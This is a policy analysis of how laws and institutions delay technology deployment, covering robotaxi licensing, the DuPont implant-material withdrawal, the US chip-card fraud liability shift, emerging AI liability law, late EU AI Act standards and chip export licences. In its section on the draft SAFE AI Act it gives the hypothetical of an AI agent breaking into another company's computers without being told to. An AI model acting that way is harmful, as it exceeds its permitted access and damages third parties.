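The split for Phoenix is fairly reliable, because the permission has a date and service began after it. The New York figures could easily be wrong by a year or more. The last row also includes non-engineering factors, such as the cost of the cars and the order in which Waymo chose its cities. Legal restrictions probably affected that order too, since Waymo had little reason to prepare for streets where it could not sell rides.

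The institutional share of New York's delay will rise quickly if the law stays the same. If Waymo's cars are ready and the state stays closed until the end of 2029, the slip would be eight years and the institutional delay about four, or half of the total instead of a fifth. Technology was the binding constraint in New York for most of the past decade, but the law has probably replaced it within the past two years.

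Nationally, the number of cars may still matter more than the closed cities. With about 4,000 cars, Waymo would have had to take many of the cars it sent to New York from other cities, so a change in the law would mostly have moved rides from one city to another. With 20,000, it could serve New York without withdrawing its cars from Phoenix, and the closed cities would start to limit the national total of rides.

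## Liability rules: medical implants, payment cards and AI

New York keeps robotaxis out by requiring a human driver. A liability rule instead determines who pays when a product causes harm, and leaves each company to decide whether selling or using the product is worth the risk. No agency records those decisions, so their effect on deployment is harder to date than that of a refused licence. Researchers have still measured it for medical implants, where fear of lawsuits cut off materials that device makers needed. Liability had the opposite effect on American payment cards, because a change in who paid for fraud pushed shops to buy equipment they had ignored for years.

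### Five cents of plastic

In the 1980s, Vitek led the American market for jaw-joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it until they found implants breaking apart inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer in the implants and was still solvent.

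*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits against DuPont, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a total of a few thousand dollars from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $60,000 a lawsuit.

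American law already protected companies in DuPont's position. A supplier of general-purpose material is not normally liable for a finished product unless the material itself is defective. But to use that protection, a supplier had to hire lawyers and go to court.

DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants (those that stay in the body for more than 30 days), and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others would sell only to buyers who promised to cover the supplier's legal costs and could prove they had the insurance to do so. Implants brought these companies so little money that they lost almost nothing by leaving. Makers of pacemakers and heart valves had no other source for some of the materials.

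Galasso and Luo's model shows why a supplier may leave instead of raising its price. Suppose device makers value a unit of plastic at amounts spread evenly between zero and $1, and the plastic costs nothing to produce. A supplier that faces no lawsuits earns most by charging 50 cents, and half the device makers buy. If each unit brings an expected 50 cents of legal costs, the most profitable price is 75 cents and only a quarter buy. Once the expected legal cost reaches $1, the supplier cannot make a profit at any price. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from jaw implants.

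To measure the effect on invention, the study compares implant patents with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. It covers 46,645 patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, sorted into 2,696 narrow categories. It leaves out jaw and breast implants, where patenting might have fallen because the products had failed.

After 1990 the other device categories averaged 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had previously averaged 0.52 fewer than the others, so they would have averaged 1.54 if that difference had continued. Their actual average was 0.56 lower, a shortfall of 36 percent. The shortfall was about four times as large in 1995 as in 1990, which fits a supply that shrank as companies withdrew one after another.

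The loss of materials was probably the main reason American implant patents fell. Patients might also have lost trust in implants, or device makers might have feared lawsuits against themselves, but foreign device makers selling in the United States would have faced both problems too. The main difference was that they could more easily buy plastic from suppliers outside the country. American implant patents fell even relative to foreign ones, and British patents granted to non-American applicants showed no measurable fall.

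Patents are only an indirect measure of how many devices reach patients. Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of device are a more direct measure, and the study finds that these fell by about half, though in a much smaller sample. Both results concern new devices. Manufacturers kept existing ones in production partly by stockpiling materials and accepting harsher contracts.

The U.S. *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* shielded suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Walter and Richards (1999), in *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, note one exception, for the silicone in breast implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years after the law, so the slump lasted about twelve or thirteen years. Galasso and Luo call their analysis of the recovery only illustrative. Patenting did not overshoot afterwards, which suggests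 that inventors abandoned the missing work rather than postponed it. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before subtracting any benefit to patients from avoiding bad implants.

Liability doesn't usually do this much damage. Earlier research found that American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Device patenting also fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, apparently because doctors there had less reason to want safer equipment. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that ordinary lawsuits reduced new product launches by the defendants and by other firms in the same device category, but not in other categories, and did not slow patenting. The jaw implant suits did more harm because they hit a company that supplied all kinds of implant makers and had almost nothing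 to gain by staying in the market.

### The card fraud deadline

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a one-time code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless. Chip cards reached the United States about 20 years after their introduction elsewhere, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. No law had kept them out, but banks had little reason to issue cards that few shops could read, and shops had little reason to buy readers for cards that few customers carried.

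Visa began planning the American switch in 2011, and on 1 October 2015 the major card networks changed their rules through their contracts with banks and merchants, without legislation. Before that date, the bank that issued a card normally bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit copy in a shop. Afterwards, the loss fell on the bank or the merchant, whichever had the weaker technology. If their technology was equal, the bank still paid, according to The Green Sheet, a magazine for payment companies. The table shows who paid under the new rule.

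| | Shop has a chip reader | Shop has no chip reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank issued a chip card** | Bank | Shop |
| **Bank issued a stripe-only card** | Bank | Bank |

This removes the coordination failure, because nobody has to guess what anyone else will do. In the game about a format for exchanging orders, a firm that adopted alone lost money. Here a bank that issues chip cards before any shop has a reader moves its counterfeit losses to the shops, so it gains as long as the fraud it avoids costs more than the cards. Once most customers carry chip cards, a shop that buys a reader moves the loss back to the bank, and far fewer counterfeits work.

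The banks did move faster than the merchants. About a year after the deadline, Mastercard said that 88 percent of its American consumer credit cards had chips, while Visa reported that only 32 percent of merchant locations had chip readers. The rule was not the only reason, because cards are cheaper to replace than terminals.

The figures below come from Visa, some of them as reported by Digital Transactions, ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018) and the payments news site PYMNTS. The first two percentages assume the total number of locations was the same as in 2016.

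| Date | Locations accepting chips | Share of locations | Visa chip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | About 9% | 159 million |
| December 2015 | 766,000 | About 17% | 212 million |
| Autumn 2016 | 1.46 million | 32% | 363 million |
| December 2017 | 2.7 million | About 60% | 481 million |
| March 2019 | 3.5 million | About 75% | 509 million |

After four years' notice, fewer than one shop in ten was ready, but the number of shops with working chip readers then nearly doubled in three months. That timing is good evidence that the deadline mattered. Still, shops might have switched soon without it, because large thefts of card data, such as the one at the retailer Target in 2013, had already made magnetic stripes look dangerous.

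Counterfeit fraud, then the main type of card fraud in the country, fell too. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) reports an 80 percent drop for December 2018, but only for merchants that had installed chip readers. Total fraud losses fell by much less because thieves moved to shops without readers and to online purchases, where chips don't help.

The deadline could not make merchants accept chip cards before they had working equipment. In early 2016 about four in five merchants still had their chip readers switched off, mainly because banks had to certify each installation and had a backlog. Some merchants sued, complaining that they were paying for fraud while they waited for certification. Visa responded that July by temporarily exempting merchants from counterfeit losses under $25.

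Petrol stations had an even harder job, since many had to replace card readers built into the pumps or the pumps themselves. The networks originally gave them until October 2017, but in December 2016 they moved the deadline to October 2020, and during the pandemic they moved it again, to April 2021. The deadline slipped by three and a half years even though the networks controlled it entirely. Each postponement also rewarded the stations that had waited and reduced the benefit to those that had already bought new pumps. A liability deadline speeds deployment only if people expect it to hold and can buy what they need in time.

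### Who pays when AI causes harm

A company pays under negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Businesses cannot use it to recover their own losses, so it would not help a retailer whose AI purchasing agent ordered the wrong stock.

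The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence in cases involving AI systems. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the 27 member states' own rules still govern those claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for EU legislation after incidents involving AI agents, some of which raise the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Rules for products on the market may not cover a system that its developer has not yet released.

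American courts are working out AI liability case by case. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several similar ones. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over the design of ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility.

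Settlements compensate families but give the next company little guidance. For example, a hospital can't learn from a confidential agreement about a companion chatbot whether it would have to pay for a missed tumour.

Legislators have not settled the question either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have exposed the largest developers to liability for catastrophic harm, in 2024. State bills then moved towards making companies publish their safety plans and away from liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. Congress was moving back towards liability by the autumn of 2026:

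- Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, meaning people who never agreed to deal with the developer, to sue it, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
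- The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, an older bill, has separate sections on the liability of developers and of the companies that deploy their systems.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and it would also create powers to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For example, a developer would be liable if its AI agent broke into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if it passed in mid-2027, they would take effect around the end of 2028.

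### Insurers as gatekeepers

Many companies leave the details of liability to their insurers, and insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms that much of the American industry uses, began offering insurers optional wording for general liability policies that excludes claims arising from generative AI. For policies that protect directors and professionals, W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

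Insurance exclusions for AI could slow deployment even if courts never award large damages. Hospitals and banks usually require their suppliers to carry insurance, so a start-up without cover cannot sell to them. Implant makers faced a similar problem when material suppliers would not sell to them without proof of insurance.

Other insurers sell policies for AI failures. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and a group of insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering chatbot errors in 2025 through a company called Armilla. Such policies help a cautious buyer only if their limits are high enough for the harm the buyer is worried about. Insurers must also estimate how often a system fails, which is hard when the developer replaces the model every few months.

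### Has liability changed where AI is used?

Chatbots for teenagers are the clearest case of lawsuits affecting AI deployment. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT a month after the Raine family sued. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters while it was defending lawsuits about minors. Lawsuits were not the only pressure, since the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry and senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors.

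In medicine, clear liability rules have not always led to fast adoption. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its maker accepted liability for the diagnoses and carried malpractice insurance, so a family doctor could use the program without taking on an eye specialist's risk. Even with liability this clear, clinics adopted the program slowly, probably because they also needed special cameras and a way to get paid for the test.

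Under a clear rule, a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. Judges have applied this rule to citations invented by AI, starting with a $5,000 fine in New York in June 2023. Lawyers kept adopting AI, but the rule affected how they use it, because somebody still has to check the work.

Developers pass on the same requirement. Anthropic's usage policy has required companies that offer legal or medical advice through its models to have a qualified professional review the output, much as DuPont used to tell implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use. The review requirement allows hospitals and law firms to use AI as an assistant but delays unsupervised use, which would provide most of the labour savings. Statistics on how many doctors use AI will not show that delay.

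The best evidence that clear rules help comes from copyright. Companies worried that publishers and artists would sue them for using AI output. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims and to pay any damages, and Google and OpenAI made similar promises within two months. The courts had not settled the copyright question, so contracts rather than legislation determined who would pay, as they had for payment cards. Nobody has measured how many extra customers these promises brought in, but the companies are unlikely to have taken on the risk unless buyers were asking for protection.

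For general office software, liability has therefore probably caused almost no institutional delay. The delay is larger where harm is severe and a professional now takes the blame, but nobody has estimated how many years it lasts, as Galasso and Luo did for the implant slump. Hospitals may be right to wait for evidence that a program is safe, in which case clearer liability rules would not bring deployment forward by much.

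### Will AI developers behave like DuPont?

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the implant problem could recur. They expect large suppliers of general-purpose inputs to withdraw when harms are hard to predict and their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued. A medical start-up that builds on a large company's model fits that description. If its product injures people and the start-up fails, the injured people's lawyers will look for a defendant that can pay, such as the model's supplier.

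There are reasons to expect a milder result for AI. Health care and law are large markets that AI developers want, whereas implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business. A start-up that loses access to one model can switch to another, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Foreign implant makers fared better in the 1990s because they too had other suppliers.

Supporters of the SAFE AI Act think liability is compatible with deployment. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said it would give developers "clear rules" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the bill would also let states set stricter rules, so a company selling nationwide could still face many different ones.

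The bill also moves liability toward the supplier, the reverse of the 1998 implant law. That can be justified, because an AI developer can test and change its model, while DuPont had no control over how Vitek designed a jaw joint. But it could also give developers a reason to refuse small customers whose mistakes would be expensive. A start-up making software for a rare disease would be more likely to be refused than a hospital chain, which can negotiate its own contract and buy its own insurance.

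## The EU AI Act and the standards that were not ready

The EU's AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before they sell certain AI systems, and it leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Those standards were due in April 2025. By early December 2026 only one had taken legal effect, and the EU had postponed the duties that depend on them. Companies could keep selling these systems in the meantime, so the late standards delayed the rules far more than they delayed the technology.

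### How the Act was meant to work

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and places almost no duties on most AI systems. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it does one of the jobs listed in Annex III, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of the first kind, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of the second. A chatbot that drafts office emails is neither, so the high-risk duties don't apply to it.

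A company must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the law sets no error rate and specifies no test. Because the duties are so broad, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to turn them into engineering instructions by writing standards in ten areas.

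*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that following such a standard is voluntary. A company that does so gains a "presumption of conformity", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. Otherwise, the company has to show for itself that its system complies. The presumption begins only when the Commission has checked the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, so publication by CEN and CENELEC isn't enough.

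Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside a company, came out in 2023, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new one.

### Eighteen months late, for the first one

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC said the work was behind schedule and would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission revised the request in June 2025. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the committee's own slides, in *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), give August 2026, which makes more sense for an extension granted in June 2025.

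CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard on 12 July 2026. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a company needs for developing, documenting and maintaining its high-risk products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, about eighteen months after the original deadline.

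The others were still unfinished that month. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets. The cybersecurity draft was due to go out for public comment by 27 August 2025 but did not until 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The risk management standard, which most of the others rely on, began as a project in April 2024 and was still a draft in October 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*.

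### Why the standards were late

The Commission requested the standards fourteen months before the EU published the Act, so the committee spent its first year writing standards for a law that legislators could still change.

Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* also counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries on the committee and describes heated disputes over working methods and rules for participation. According to the committee's slides for the Council, many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. This fits Simcoe's finding that commercial interest slows committees.

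Much of what the standards had to cover had no settled practice to write down. A connection protocol for AI agents can be tested by checking whether it delivers a message. A standard on bias has to define how to measure unfairness in a hiring tool, and people disagree about that for political reasons as much as technical ones. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge) found that the Commission took an exceptionally active part in the working groups, especially on fundamental rights. The paper warns that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards, but it doesn't measure whether the interference slowed the work.

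Smith points out that late standards are normal in the EU. The revision of one cement standard has taken more than a decade. No standard for the new cybersecurity duties on radio equipment existed until 2025, so as those duties approached, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment. A forecaster in 2023 who looked at those cases rather than the Commission's deadline would have expected the AI standards to be late.

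In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on their AI standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version. The target was the last quarter of 2026. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key participants opposed the change. The European Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* on 27 November 2026.

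### The 2026 amendment

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the duties would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or equivalent guidance were available for the listed uses, and twelve months after for regulated products. The proposal also set latest start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, whether or not the standards were ready.

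Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and turned those latest dates into fixed ones. Under the Commission's version, the duties could have started earlier, on a date nobody could have known in advance, and companies on the drafting committee would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but like the Commission's latest dates, they could arrive before the standards are ready.

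The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the change. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original duties would have begun.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
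| Telling people they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

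The amendment therefore delayed the duties for CV-screening software by 16 months and those for surgical robots by 12. It also took machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission will instead write the AI requirements for machines into the existing machinery law, and they are to apply by August 2028.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, says that the bans and the duties for general-purpose models were never suspended, though a company could easily misread the headlines as a delay to the whole Act. Those models have no harmonised standards either, because the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission points their makers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of conformity.

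### Did the missing standards keep products off the market?

The late standards did not legally prevent companies from selling CV software in Europe. The Act's high-risk duties had not taken effect when the standards missed their deadline, and the EU postponed the duties before they did. The institutional delay, measured as the time a legal bar added to deployment, is therefore zero. Job applicants and patients will get the Act's protections later than planned, though privacy and discrimination law still covers them.

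The answer might have been different if the dates had not changed. For most listed uses, companies assess their own systems with or without a standard, so they could have kept selling, at a higher cost and with more legal risk. But makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must get approval from an outside assessment body if there is no harmonised standard, and EU countries were late in setting up the system for designating those bodies. Some of these products probably would have been kept off the market, as radio makers had feared theirs would be.

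The amendment also confirms an exemption that rewards selling early. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company with a CV sorter nearly ready in the autumn of 2027 therefore has reason to hurry. Software that changes every few months will soon lose the exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

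**Did uncertainty make buyers wait?** A bank might put off buying a credit-scoring system because it can't tell whether the system will be legal in two years. That would be an institutional delay, but there would be no refusal to record, as with delays caused by unclear liability.

The evidence that late standards slowed AI adoption is mostly about the burden on sellers. *Making digital regulation work*, on the OECD's AI policy site, uses interviews with 23 leading European AI providers to estimate that implementing a single standard takes six to twelve months. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, the research arm of an investment firm, ran the study, and both have an interest in lighter rules. Providers' complaints about slow compliance also don't show how many customers postponed a purchase.

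Adoption figures give the claim little support. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, while the standards were being delayed. In 2025 the share was 42 percent in Denmark and about 5 percent in Romania. Both countries were subject to the same Act and waiting for the same standards, so something else explains most of the gap.

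That is a weak test for high-risk systems, since most of the AI in Eurostat's survey is ordinary office software. Some banks, hospitals and employers have probably waited, and a buyer who decided in mid-2024 to wait for the full set of standards is still waiting. Even the full set would leave such a buyer with open questions, because the risk management draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. A reasonable guess is no delay for most business AI and a delay of a few months to two years for cautious buyers of high-risk systems.

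### AI products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived in the EU months after their release elsewhere. The companies and regulators involved mostly attributed the delays to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to competitors. People often blame the AI Act instead.

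| Product | Announced reason | Law | Delay in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Irish privacy regulator wanted more information | GDPR | Nearly 4 months |
| Meta AI assistant, 2024 | Irish regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts | GDPR | 11 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024 | Duty to work with rivals' products | DMA | 5 months |
| Meta's image-reading Llama models, 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation | Mainly GDPR | Withheld |
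| Apple's live translation on AirPods, 2025 | Duty to work with rivals' products | DMA | 3 months |

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its AI writing and image tools, in the EU because of the DMA. The tools reached American iPhones that October and European ones at the end of March 2025. Europeans could use them on Macs from October, since the DMA's obligations covered Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between these devices, so it can't have caused the delay.

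Five months also overstates what most Europeans lost. Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought the tools to EU iPhones, so a German speaker in Munich got them in German on the same day as one in Zurich, outside the EU. Both had to wait for the translation. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an admission that it wanted to avoid competition, while Apple said it was protecting users' security. Either way, nobody had refused Apple permission, and it chose to wait.

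Meta's delay had a clearer regulatory trigger. The company had planned to train its models on public posts by European adults, but paused in June 2024 at the Irish Data Protection Commission's request. Meta said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product, and held the assistant back. Meta launched the assistant in March 2025 with text chat only, and said it had not trained the model on EU users' data. It could apparently have launched that version much earlier, so the regulator's request accounts for only part of the eleven months.

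The Llama case is the most serious of the five because it had no end date. Meta's 2024 and 2025 licences for its image-reading models gave companies based in the EU no right to build on them. These companies could choose other models, some also free to download, so the harm to any one company was probably small. The useful pattern for forecasters is that large consumer AI products usually reached the EU within a year, after delays caused by privacy and competition law.

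### Relief or borrowed time

Industry wanted the postponement but got less than it asked for. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, called for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. In *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, Clancy (2026) reports that European banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the delay, though from August they still had to tell customers about chatbots.

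Critics object to the amendment for opposite reasons. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU delayed the demands without fixing them. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions had opposed the wider package of digital reforms in November 2025 because they said it weakened people's rights. Both objections can be right, since the amendment keeps nearly all of the duties, as Raposo complains, but leaves job applicants without their protection for sixteen months.

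Raposo's point about time is the stronger one for a forecast. The first standard took almost a year to go from public consultation to legal effect. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard, whose consultation opened in May 2026, would take effect in about May 2027. If companies then need six to twelve months to implement it, they would finish between November 2027 and May 2028, but the deadline is 2 December 2027. They would also have to work on several other standards at the same time.

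A second postponement may therefore be as likely as not. American petrol stations that put off buying chip readers benefited each time the card networks postponed the deadline, and European companies now have a similar reason to delay their preparations. The more of them that do, the harder it will be for the EU to keep the December 2027 deadline.

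## Chip export licences and power for data centres

The EU AI Act regulates finished AI products, but governments and utilities also control the chips and electricity that every AI service needs. A shortage of either can delay deployment even when the model works and is legal to deploy. China's developers are short of chips. They have less trouble getting electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes as China's edge over the United States. American developers can buy the best chips but may wait years for the power to run them.

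### How a chip export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence. It relies mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology.

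The seller applies for a licence, naming the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. In principle it has 90 days to decide or refer a disagreement to the president, though it can pause the count while it waits for information. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they judge each sale on its merits.

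In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a faster successor to the H100, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that applicants must show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

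### Chip licences from 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that left close allies mostly free to buy chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept China shut out. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps delayed no shipments. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. According to a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2026), this confusion let Chinese firms buy high-end components without a licence for over a year.

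Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, to fall below US export limits. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence anyway. In July Nvidia applied to resume sales and said officials had assured it that the licences would come promptly, Wccftech reports. They came in August, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security. H20 sales had reached $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began. In the next quarter Nvidia sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, and in the quarter after that, even with licences, it sold only about $50 million worth.

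**Gulf buyers.** In May 2025 President Trump announced AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, including a plan for the Emirates to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Six months later, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. G42's maximum was 7 percent of the most the Emirates could import in a year under the plan.

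Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. In May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American clearance but none had received a chip. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes an official telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

| Sale | Announced | US permission | First deliveries | Wait |
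|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 to China (restart) | July 2025 | August 2025 | Almost none | Bulk sales never resumed |
| GB300 to G42 and Humain | May 2025 | November 2025 | After the approval | More than 6 months |
| H200 to China | December 2025 | By May 2026 | Between May and mid-July 2026 | 5 to 7 months |

These waits are measured from an announcement, but Nvidia had been selling the H200 elsewhere since 2024, so the institutional delay for Chinese buyers was about two years. By the time they got the H200, Nvidia had newer chips with roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

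By May, American permission was no longer the main limit on H200 sales. China also controls imports, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Beijing approving them one company at a time. ByteDance and Tencent had American clearance for up to 100,000 chips each but had received only about 10,000 each by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

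AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026 companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the US approved 879,000. If five Chinese companies each received 10,000 H200s, about 6 percent of the approved chips arrived, and a forecaster who counted licences would have overestimated deliveries more than tenfold. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

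### What the restrictions did to AI in China

The research group Epoch AI used satellite photographs to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated how much heat the visible cooling equipment could remove, calculated from that how much power the buildings could use, and then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus holds about 113,000 Huawei chips with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Horinger's computing power could be as low as 36,000 H100s or as high as 141,000, which is between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's.

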